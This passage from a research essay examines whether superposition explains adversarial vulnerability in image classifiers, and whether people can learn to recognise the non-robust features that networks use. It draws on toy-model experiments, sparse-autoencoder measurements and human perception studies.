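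An attacker can choose inputs in which this rarity does not hold. Take a layer with 320 neurons that stores 1,600 features. Geometrically, the typical overlap between two feature directions must be at least 0.05. Suppose a photograph without ears contains ten other features, each with strength 1, and each raises or lowers the reading for "ear" by 0.05. These effects mostly cancel out, and even if all ten raised the reading, it would reach only 0.5. The network can therefore ignore readings up to 0.5.

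An attacker could change each of the 1,599 other features by 0.008, up if its overlap with "ear" is positive and down if it is negative. Each change adds only 0.0004 to the reading, but together they add 0.64, and the network detects an ear. The attack has a Euclidean length of 0.32, a tenth that of the original input. If the features did not overlap, an attack of that length could raise the reading by at most 0.32, too little for the network to detect an ear. The arithmetic is the same as in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels.

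The damage depends on how many features share each dimension. The best attack of a given length on feature *j* changes its reading in proportion to the length of the list of overlaps (*w*₁·*w*ⱼ, *w*₂·*w*ⱼ, …), including the overlap of 1 with itself. For *n* features in *m* dimensions, the squared length of this list, averaged over all features, obeys

$$\frac1n\sum_{j}\sum_{i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac nm$$

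With 1,600 features in 320 dimensions, the best attack on a typical feature does about five times as much squared damage as it would if the features didn't overlap.

### The first evidence and Casper's objections

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) connected superposition with adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. Without superposition, the weights that produce the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but with it they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). Each ε gives an attacker another way to change that output.

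They limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. Using gradients to search for attacks worked badly when features were very rare, because most of the ReLUs then output zero, leaving no gradient to follow. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

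More data would not fix this weakness, since a network that fits unlimited data with rare features still does best by using superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition would also explain why robust networks are less accurate (they have room for fewer features) and easier to interpret, but they hesitated to say how many real adversarial examples it causes. Adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy networks, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input.

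Casper discussed these results in his 2023 post but still favoured non-robust features as the explanation. He objected that the experiment showed only a correlation. A network that learns more features might be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to use.

Casper also criticised the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. In a ReLU classifier without bias terms, doubling a layer's weights quadruples this measure but leaves every classification unchanged. A reader replied that the toy networks differ from such classifiers because they use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so doubling the weights makes the outputs four times too large and increases the loss. The reader agreed that the measure does not carry over to other networks, but added that Elhage and colleagues had a second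 measure that does not depend on scale and broadly agrees with the first. Casper accepted the correction about the shared weights.

Casper gave most weight to a 2022 finding by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. If narrow layers pack features more tightly and tight packing causes brittleness, the deep networks should have been less robust. The reader saw no reason to expect more superposition in the deep networks if both kinds learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper answered that each layer has to carry a certain amount of information about the image, so a narrow layer must carry more per neuron.

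Neither of them had measurements of superposition in those networks. A deep network can also discard information it no longer needs from one layer to the next, so its narrow layers may not be more crowded. The result is therefore weak evidence against superposition as a cause. The objection about correlation was stronger, and answering it required experiments that changed superposition and robustness separately.

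### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tried to do this. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of networks. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in 10% to 100% of inputs. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them. They attacked the networks by adding a little noise and then taking one step along the gradient, again with a perturbation a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, as in the example with two features in one dimension. Gorton and Lewis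 could not fully explain this dip.

They then ran the experiment in reverse, training new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks were more robust than the earlier ones and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Attacks on the non-robust network activated many overlapping features at once, whereas the robust network responded to attacked inputs much as it did to ordinary ones.

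These results go beyond a correlation, but they only partly answer Casper. Making features rarer simultaneously changes the data, the number of features a network stores and the overlap between them, so the result can't show whether the overlap or the number of features causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training keeps the data fixed, but it shows that robustness affects superposition, which could be true even if superposition has little effect on robustness. Some robust networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the total amount.

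In a real network nobody knows the features in advance, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Each *d*ᵢ is a dictionary entry and *z*ᵢ is its strength. Training makes the reconstruction *ĥ* close to *h* while holding most *z*ᵢ at zero, either by penalizing their total size or by keeping only the *k* largest. If the method works, each entry corresponds to one of the network's own features, even where the features overlap.

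Gorton and Lewis trained such dictionaries on four ResNet18 image classifiers, one trained normally and three trained against increasingly strong adversarial attacks. Whether 8, 16 or 32 entries could be active at a time, the dictionaries reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Heavy superposition makes activations harder to reconstruct, so they inferred that adversarial training had reduced it. They said they could not think of another change that would lower the reconstruction error.

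One possible explanation is that robust networks respond to fewer features. If a layer has 100 features whose directions are at right angles, and all are active at once, a dictionary limited to 32 entries has to leave most of them out. If robust training removed 60 of the features, the reconstruction would improve even though there was no superposition before or after.

Attacks also changed how many dictionary entries were active. In the last stage of the ResNet18, an ordinary image activated 126 entries on average, and an image altered by a strong attack activated 351. A weaker one-step attack raised the average only to 128. A plotting error had at first exaggerated these differences, and Gorton and Lewis corrected it in September 2025. If attacks work by activating many overlapping features, we would expect the large increase. But the dictionary was trained on activations from ordinary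 images, and it might also need more entries to describe any activations unlike those.

Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to change superposition in the real network and test whether robustness changed as a result, so they could not determine how much it contributes to real adversarial examples. They think it may be the primary cause. If it is, they argue, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, because superposition lets a network imitate a much larger one.

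### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, the overlaps should predict what successful attacks look like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a task in which each input contains pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network had to squeeze this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The best attack that moves an input from class *j* towards class *k* is then

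$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where *W*ₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. In other words, the attacker should change the evidence for every class in proportion to how far its direction overlaps with *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ, including classes that have nothing to do with *j* or *k*.

Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely. The cosine between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes. This match was expected, because the attacks follow the gradient, and the formula gives the gradient of the difference between the two scores in any linear network, with or without superposition.

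The more informative experiments varied how much the features overlapped. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. In a layer with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 75.8% with two, 31.0% with three and 11.1% with four. During training, the researchers also kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

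Every piece of evidence in this task is simple and clearly related to its class, and small changes to it fool the network only because the features' directions overlap. This shows that features people can fully understand can still make a network fragile. Stevinson and colleagues therefore think robustness depends on how the network represents a feature as well as on the feature itself, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think it depends on the feature alone. The same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where its direction overlaps with others.

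They also offer a different explanation of why an attack on one network often fools others. When the pieces of evidence were independent of one another, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes next to each other in a circle tended to occur together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer because the data lead networks to store legible features in similar ways, so transfer alone cannot show that networks share features that are fragile in themselves.

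Crowding is common in image classifiers. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues then turned to photographs, training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output and varying its width. The table shows the average overlap between class directions, and how well these overlaps predicted an attack's effect on classes other than its source and target (1 is a perfect correlation). The last two columns come from a separate comparison with the same widths. In all these tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

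| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation with attacks | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the attacks well. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as the overlaps implied. The pattern also appeared without a deliberately narrow layer when weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushed the network to use fewer dimensions.

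Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap between classes but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points (last column), while standard accuracy rose by more than 31. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the fragility does not come from a general lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with standard accuracy. But the figures also suggest that overlap in this layer is not the main reason these networks are fragile. Attacks still succeeded when little overlap remained, and they may have exploited superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or patterns that are fragile without any overlap.

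Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they say that other causes exist. The linear classifier with 10,000 weak features is clearly vulnerable for another reason. A small attack reverses nearly all its answers, even though it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

### When robust networks use more features

If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a measure to test this in networks whose features are unknown. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and work out each dictionary entry's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is then

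$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. The measure of superposition is the number of effective features, *F*, divided by the number of neurons, so a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. On toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

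Bereska and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10, with attacks of different strengths. When the network had to tell only two classes apart, adversarial training increased the number of effective features to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, the number usually fell, by up to 60%. Among networks with a single hidden layer, the narrowest lost features on every task, while the widest gained features even with ten classes.

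The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one with too little capacity has to drop some. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the late layers no longer gained features.

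Gorton and Lewis had found signs of less superposition in robust ResNet18s, but their result may be compatible with that of Bereska and colleagues. Their networks had to recognise the thousand classes of ImageNet, which leaves much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10 does. Gorton and Lewis also measured reconstruction error, whereas Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly activation is spread across a dictionary.

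However, a larger number of effective features does not necessarily mean more interference. A layer with 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 400 and still have a separate direction for each. The measure also does not capture the angles between features, which determine what an attacker can do. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. They also leave several patterns unexplained, including cases where moderate adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. Their results contradict the prediction that robustness always means fewer features, but do not show that interference is harmless.

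They also complicate the explanation of why robust networks look clearer to people. If clarity came only from having fewer features to untangle, networks that gained features should have become harder to read. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training might replace obscure features with a larger number of recognisable ones, or that only the networks that lose features become clearer. They did not measure how interpretable the networks were.

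### Do fragile features go first?

The results on adversarial training fit two causal explanations. Training against attacks may force features to overlap less, which leaves room for fewer of them. Or it may first discard features that are fragile in themselves, and superposition then falls because fewer features are left. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues for the second explanation, using the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions.

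In a first experiment, where all the features had the same distribution, adversarially trained networks stored fewer features than standard networks, as Gorton and Lewis had found. Elimadi then built a data set with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, to represent robust and non-robust features respectively. At each of four levels of rarity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100.

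The data make such a clean result almost inevitable. When features are rarest, a strong feature has a value of about 5.7 when present and a weak one about 0.19. A typical input contains about three strong features, so an attack a tenth as long as the input has a length of about 0.9, nearly five times the value of a weak feature. An attacker can therefore erase a weak feature or add one that wasn't there. Leaving out a weak feature also adds very little to the network's loss, because the loss squares the errors and a strong feature counts 900 times as much.

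The weak features also do not meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, which requires a feature to predict a label. Elimadi's network only reconstructs its input, and the data have no labels. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting is an approximation. The experiment shows that robust training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features when the data contain such features and the training objective does not strongly reward keeping them.

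The first experiment suggests the opposite causal order. All 100 features had the same size and were equally rare, so none was more fragile than the others before training. The adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than the standard networks did, probably because storing them all would have created too much interference. Both causal orders can therefore occur in the same toy network, depending on the data.

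### Legible features or alien ones?

For understanding a network, the causal order matters less than whether people can understand its features. If brittleness comes from interference among understandable features, a good dictionary could make a non-robust network largely readable. It would list features such as ears, fur and wheels, and a person could follow how these lead to an answer on an ordinary photograph. Casper's conclusion would be wrong for such a network, because its fragility would come from how it stores features, not from what they are. If people can't understand the features, a perfect dictionary would separate them just as well, but many of its entries would still look like noise.

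Even in the favourable case, people could understand the network intuitively on ordinary images and still need a computer to explain its errors under attack. In the layer with 1,600 features, if their directions are spread evenly, the 1,599 tiny changes move the activations in exactly the direction that stands for "ear". A dictionary for that layer would show an ear with strength 0.64, because nothing in the layer distinguishes the attack from a faint real ear. The explanation "the network detected an ear" would be faithful, but it would not explain why the network detected one. That would require tracing the signal back to 1,599 contributions of 0.0004 each. Each contribution could be legible, but nobody could add them all up without calculation.

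The evidence so far suggests that packing many features into few neurons explains only part of the brittleness. Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues establish that interference alone can make a network fragile. But interference among visible features does not easily explain the fixed-target experiment, where the network learned to recognise the right class even though the visible content pointed to the wrong one. Some features that real networks use are therefore probably fragile in themselves, and they may also be in superposition.

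An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to remove the overlap but keep the features. A simple first step would be to repeat Elimadi's second experiment with 100 dimensions instead of 20, which would give every feature its own direction. If adversarial training still dropped the 70 weak features, the cause would be their fragility rather than a lack of room.

In the decisive version of the experiment, researchers would train two networks on the same photographs without any attacks, one of them with a design that keeps features apart in every layer. They would then compare the networks' robust accuracy at equal standard accuracy. Bereska and colleagues suggest using softmax linear units for this, a type of neuron that could limit superposition. If interference is the main cause of the brittleness, the network with separated features should be much more robust. If the features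 themselves are fragile, both networks should fail under similar attacks.

The comparison would work only if both networks had learned the same features, because a network that is forced to keep features apart might drop the fragile ones. Researchers could check this by training one dictionary on both networks, which Bereska and colleagues propose for comparing standard and robust networks. They would also need evidence that the dictionary had found real features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. If the shared dictionary passed stricter tests, researchers could test whether people recognise what the entries that attacks change most represent.

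## Can people learn to recognise non-robust features?

Non-robust features need not be incomprehensible to people, although Ilyas and colleagues treated them that way. Comprehending a feature can mean at least four different abilities. People may see the feature at a glance, as they see that a dog has pointed ears. They may learn to see it, as radiologists learn to spot a faint fracture. They may also be able to describe it in words or a formula, or use it to predict the network's output.

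Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. Most people recognise a friend's face but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd. People can describe the average of the 10,000 weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, but they can't recognise it. Each number varies so much that nobody could tell by looking whether they average 0.03 or −0.03. Yet "the average of these 10,000 numbers" is a complete description, and anyone with a computer could use it to predict the answers of a classifier that uses only this average. A display could draw the average as a bar above or below a line, which people would read instantly, though they would be seeing the bar and not the pattern in the numbers.

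The perturbation set contains only changes that people don't notice, so a feature's brittleness is mainly evidence that people can't see it at a glance. Casper's pessimism about intuitive understanding needs more support. Unless practice or a better display can help, he is right about the average of 10,000 numbers, which people can apply only by calculating. Whether he is right about real networks depends on what their non-robust features are like.

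### Drawing a non-robust feature

The easiest features to examine are weighted sums of pixel values, because a computer can display the weights as a picture. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that an attack affects such a feature in a very simple way. Let *a* be the list of weights, and divide the sum by its standard deviation over all images, ‖*a*‖_Σ, so that the feature *f* has a variance of one. Then

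$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The left side is the feature's robust usefulness, its average agreement with the label under the worst attack. The first term on the right is its ordinary correlation with the label, and the second measures its non-robustness. ‖*a*‖\_\* is the most that an attack of size 1 can move the weighted sum. It equals the length of *a* if the attack is limited by Euclidean distance, and the sum of the weights' absolute values if the limit applies to each pixel value separately.

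The formula distinguishes between the two features compared earlier, which were equally accurate but had centres of ±1 and ±0.05. Both have a correlation of 0.89 with the label. Under an attack of 0.1, the second term is 0.09 for the large feature and 1.79 for the small one, so their robust usefulness is 0.80 and −0.89 respectively.

Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. He split the pictures into singular vectors, which are independent patterns of pixel values ordered by how strongly the pictures vary along them. The finely detailed patterns were both the least robust and the least useful. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined patterns to build features that were.

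One method collects all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, gives each the sign that makes it agree with the label, and adds them up. Goh thinks such an ensemble comes closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Similarly, the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues each have a correlation of only 0.03 with the label, but their sum has a correlation of 0.95, which an attack of 0.06 per value turns into −0.95. Such sums are hard for people to grasp by eye because no single part carries much information.

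His other method mixes a useful, robust pattern with a useless, fragile one. For example, the large feature, with centres of ±1, can be added to 100 times a pure noise value with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mixture still has a correlation of 0.67 with the label. But the factor of 100 amplifies an attacker's changes to the noise value, so a Euclidean attack of size 0.1 lowers the mixture's robust usefulness to −6. The mixture therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although everything useful in it is robust. A person could understand what it contributes to accuracy by looking at the robust part alone.

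Mixtures of this kind cannot explain the fixed-target experiment, as Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in their reply to Goh. A small attack changes only the useless part of a mixture, so a network trained on the altered pictures would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class and would fail on ordinary photographs.

In real photographs, fine detail is a likely source of fragile features. Researchers filtered ImageNet pictures to keep only the finest detail, then trained and tested networks on them. The filtered pictures looked plain grey to people, but the networks chose the correct class out of 1,000 for half of them. Standard networks also cope well with coarse disturbances, such as gradual changes in brightness across the image, but badly with finer ones.

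However, the detail became easy to see when the researchers stretched the contrast of the filtered pictures. People had missed it partly because it was faint, which a display can correct. Recognising a dog by this detail would take much more than noticing it.

### Pieces of familiar patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of recognisable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. They describe these features as entangled with robust ones. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to statistical quirks of the data set that are unrelated to the visible animal.

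To find out, they trained classifiers on relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that the classifiers would rely on non-robust features. They then tested them on images rebuilt from the features of a robust network, in which only robust features should indicate the right class. A classifier that relied on unrelated quirks should fail on these images, but one that relied on whiskers could do better, because rebuilding a cat's face may also rebuild its whiskers.

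The table shows the accuracy of these classifiers. ImageNet-9 is a set of small ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. The ranges cover four robust networks trained against attacks of different sizes.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, rebuilt | ImageNet-9, ordinary | ImageNet-9, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
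| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on fixed targets, the stricter test, did barely better than guessing. Springer and colleagues still count this as support, because the visible content should have misled the classifier and pushed its accuracy below 10%. The ImageNet-9 result is clearer, but its 11.1% baseline may be too low, because it uses the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet, where dogs are far more common than other animals. Robust networks are also still somewhat sensitive to faint patterns, and the rebuilt images may contain some of these.

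The idea still matters for human understanding because an adversarial perturbation shows the smallest change that triggers a feature, which may look nothing like what triggers it in ordinary photographs. A pattern that looks like static could activate a feature that normally responds to whiskers. If so, people have been judging non-robust features from the wrong pictures, and photographs that strongly activate a feature might explain it better than a perturbation does. Springer and colleagues did not test this on people.

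### Do adversarial changes affect people?

Researchers have instead tested whether people respond to adversarial images in the same way as networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed image changes to fool ten networks at once. In front of each network they put a filter that imitated the blurring in the human eye. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashing random patterns, and the viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The changes altered brightness by up to 32 of 255 steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and were large enough to notice.

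Such changes might cause errors simply by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also added the same changes upside down. The upside-down changes hardly affected two networks that had not been used to design the attack. People made more errors with the upright changes than with the upside-down ones. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who judged pets, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data and estimate that the upright changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

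In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the attack had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target more often than chance in all three groups. The effect was clear when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues kept the changes small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still recognise the original object.

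In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess a network's answers, with no time limit. They recruited about 200 people for most of their eight experiments. Several experiments used 48 images that an algorithm had built from scratch and that a network confidently classified as things like a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, 98% agreed with the network more often than chance. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% still did.

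These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that chance is one match in 48, so a person with only two matches counted as agreeing with the network. By this measure, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, none agreed with the network on as many as half of the images. The table gives the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the original data.

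| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from scratch | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Built from scratch | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Built from scratch | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
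| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also depended on which alternative labels people were offered. A network classified one image, which contained a bright orange curve, as a volcano with over 99% confidence. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, because these can also contain such a curve. With ten images and alternatives of this kind, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, it was 49.8%. People apparently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, but could not tell which of the plausible labels was the network's. The researchers also made new images of static that networks classified confidently, and people did no better than chance on these.

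Most of these images provide little evidence about non-robust features in photographs, because many have no original photograph and others contain a conspicuous patch. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they suggest that the obstacle may be human eyesight, or even the screen, because such changes can be too small to alter any pixel that a monitor displays.

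Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and networks. A single algorithm produced some images that people could interpret and others they could not, and networks also fail after obvious changes in colour or pose. Both explanations could be right, for different attacks. Magnification can overcome a limit of eyesight, but it would not help people who see a pattern clearly but do not connect it with a class.

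Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to testing the faint changes that attacks usually make. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, an attack had pushed one copy of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which picture looked more like a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and 389 people took part.

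Even when the changes were limited to two steps, people tended to choose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the class in question, but they did so on only 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the changes chose that copy on 85.3% of trials. The effect grew with the size of the changes.

People also compared attacks from a vision transformer with attacks from a convolutional network, an older design built from small local filters, and judged the transformer's to be more like the target class about six times out of ten. The transformer's changes contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly related to how strong those edges were. People may therefore have been influenced at least partly by familiar visible structure.

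### Being influenced is not understanding

Someone who chooses correctly 52% of the time has learned a little of the pattern but can hardly use it. If the judgements were independent and equally reliable, reaching 95% accuracy would take a majority vote of about 1,700 of them. Each judgement is then much like one of the weak features that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

The human visual system evidently responds to some of the patterns that networks use, which counts against the idea that they are completely alien to people. But the effect in the omelette experiment was small, and participants only had to choose a picture. The result does not show that people can describe what influenced them, recognise the patterns or predict a network's answers from them.

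There is very little evidence on whether practice helps. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with coloured static, people became more accurate over eight trials. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, and each new label belonged to a different image. People who had confidently matched a few images could rule those out on later trials, so their accuracy could rise without any change in how well they saw the patterns.

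A better experiment would train volunteers on the faint changes themselves. Researchers could take the changes from the relabelled set with random targets, magnify them, and show them without the photographs. After each guess, volunteers would be told which class the attack had targeted. They would then classify new changes, including some made with a different network. If they succeeded, a final test could use ordinary photographs with the fine detail magnified. Success on that test would show that people can learn to see at least some non-robust features, given the right display.

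### Artefacts or real patterns?

If volunteers failed to learn to recognise non-robust features, it would still be unclear what they had missed. A pattern that predicts the class of new photographs may be a real property of the objects in them, but Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that it could also be an artefact, a by-product of how an instrument or method processes its input.

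Non-robust features might predict classes only because of how networks process photographs. A lens flare is a comparable artefact that helps to predict where the light source is, but nobody standing in the scene would see it, because the camera's lens produces it. The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is similar. When a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots near the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

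Non-robust features could also be real patterns that people are not equipped to detect. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, so a bird's plumage can look dull to people but strikingly marked to another bird. Buckner speculates that the networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on patterns of this kind, spread across the whole protein. AlphaFold, DeepMind's folding network, beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins when it first entered the field's main competition. If it did so by using patterns that people cannot grasp, scientists who refused to rely on such patterns would give up predictive power.

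Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers could classify the features and find out which design choices in a network produce each type. They could check whether very different methods find the same feature in the same data. They could also change the feature and see whether anything else in the world changes. He begins the classification with Goh's constructions. Ensembles might deserve a place in science, much as textures do, but mixtures of a robust and a useless pattern do not, because a better feature can always replace them.

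Several network designs learned the non-robust features, but the networks that Li and colleagues trained without labels made little use of them. The intervention test suits proteins better than photographs, because changing a photograph's pixels never changes the animal it shows.

Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, which assumes an answer to a question that the experiments left open. His examples suggest that people can understand artefacts, as well as patterns they cannot see. Photographers understand lens flares because they know how lenses work, and biologists can use instruments to study the colours that birds see. Buckner expects that explanations built on features nobody can intuitively grasp will rarely give people a feeling of understanding. But he adds that an explanation can be precise, accurate and well connected to other theories without giving people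 that feeling.

### Teaching people machine concepts

People have learned from machines in at least one domain where machines are far better, which is chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, and that people can learn it.

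Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) note in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that each of the grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind, and that Schut and colleagues looked specifically for concepts that were both new and teachable. The study therefore shows that experts can learn some of the concepts a machine uses, but not that they could learn all of them.

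Non-robust features are probably harder to teach than chess concepts. A grandmaster can see every piece on the board and play out the next moves to find out why an idea works. Someone looking at a photograph may not see the relevant faint pattern, and has no obvious way to work out why it is associated with frogs. Magnification could make the pattern visible. Not understanding the association might not stop people from recognising the pattern, since they can learn to tell things apart without knowing why they differ, but it would limit how well they could explain it.

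Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words for machine concepts. Researchers who use a familiar word such as "sentiment" may assume that a network's concept matches their own. A new word avoids that assumption, and people can combine it with words they already know. Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google, by adding a word to its vocabulary and adjusting only the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

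In one test, Hewitt and colleagues trained the word to stand for whatever made Gemma rate its own answers highly. A request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense produced an effusive answer. The opposite request produced a refusal, and refusals were often among the answers that Gemma rated lowest. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 over 50 answers to the first request and 3.2 over 50 answers to the second. People can begin to work out the word's meaning from such answers, but the researchers did not test how well they could do this.

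They do not expect new words to make every machine concept intelligible. In their view, "humans will not be able to reason over adversarial examples". Their evidence is that nobody can yet explain why one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, but this does not establish a permanent limit. They also accept that any concept may have a long description in ordinary language, and that naming something does not mean understanding it.

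How much a new word would help with a non-robust feature depends on what the feature responds to. If Springer and colleagues are right about whiskers and noses, people could learn the word from examples, as they learn the names of unfamiliar textures. If the feature is a sum of thousands of faint patterns, a word would let people refer to it, but they would need a display to show its value for each photograph before they could use it to predict what a network would do.

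## Does the argument hold for language models?

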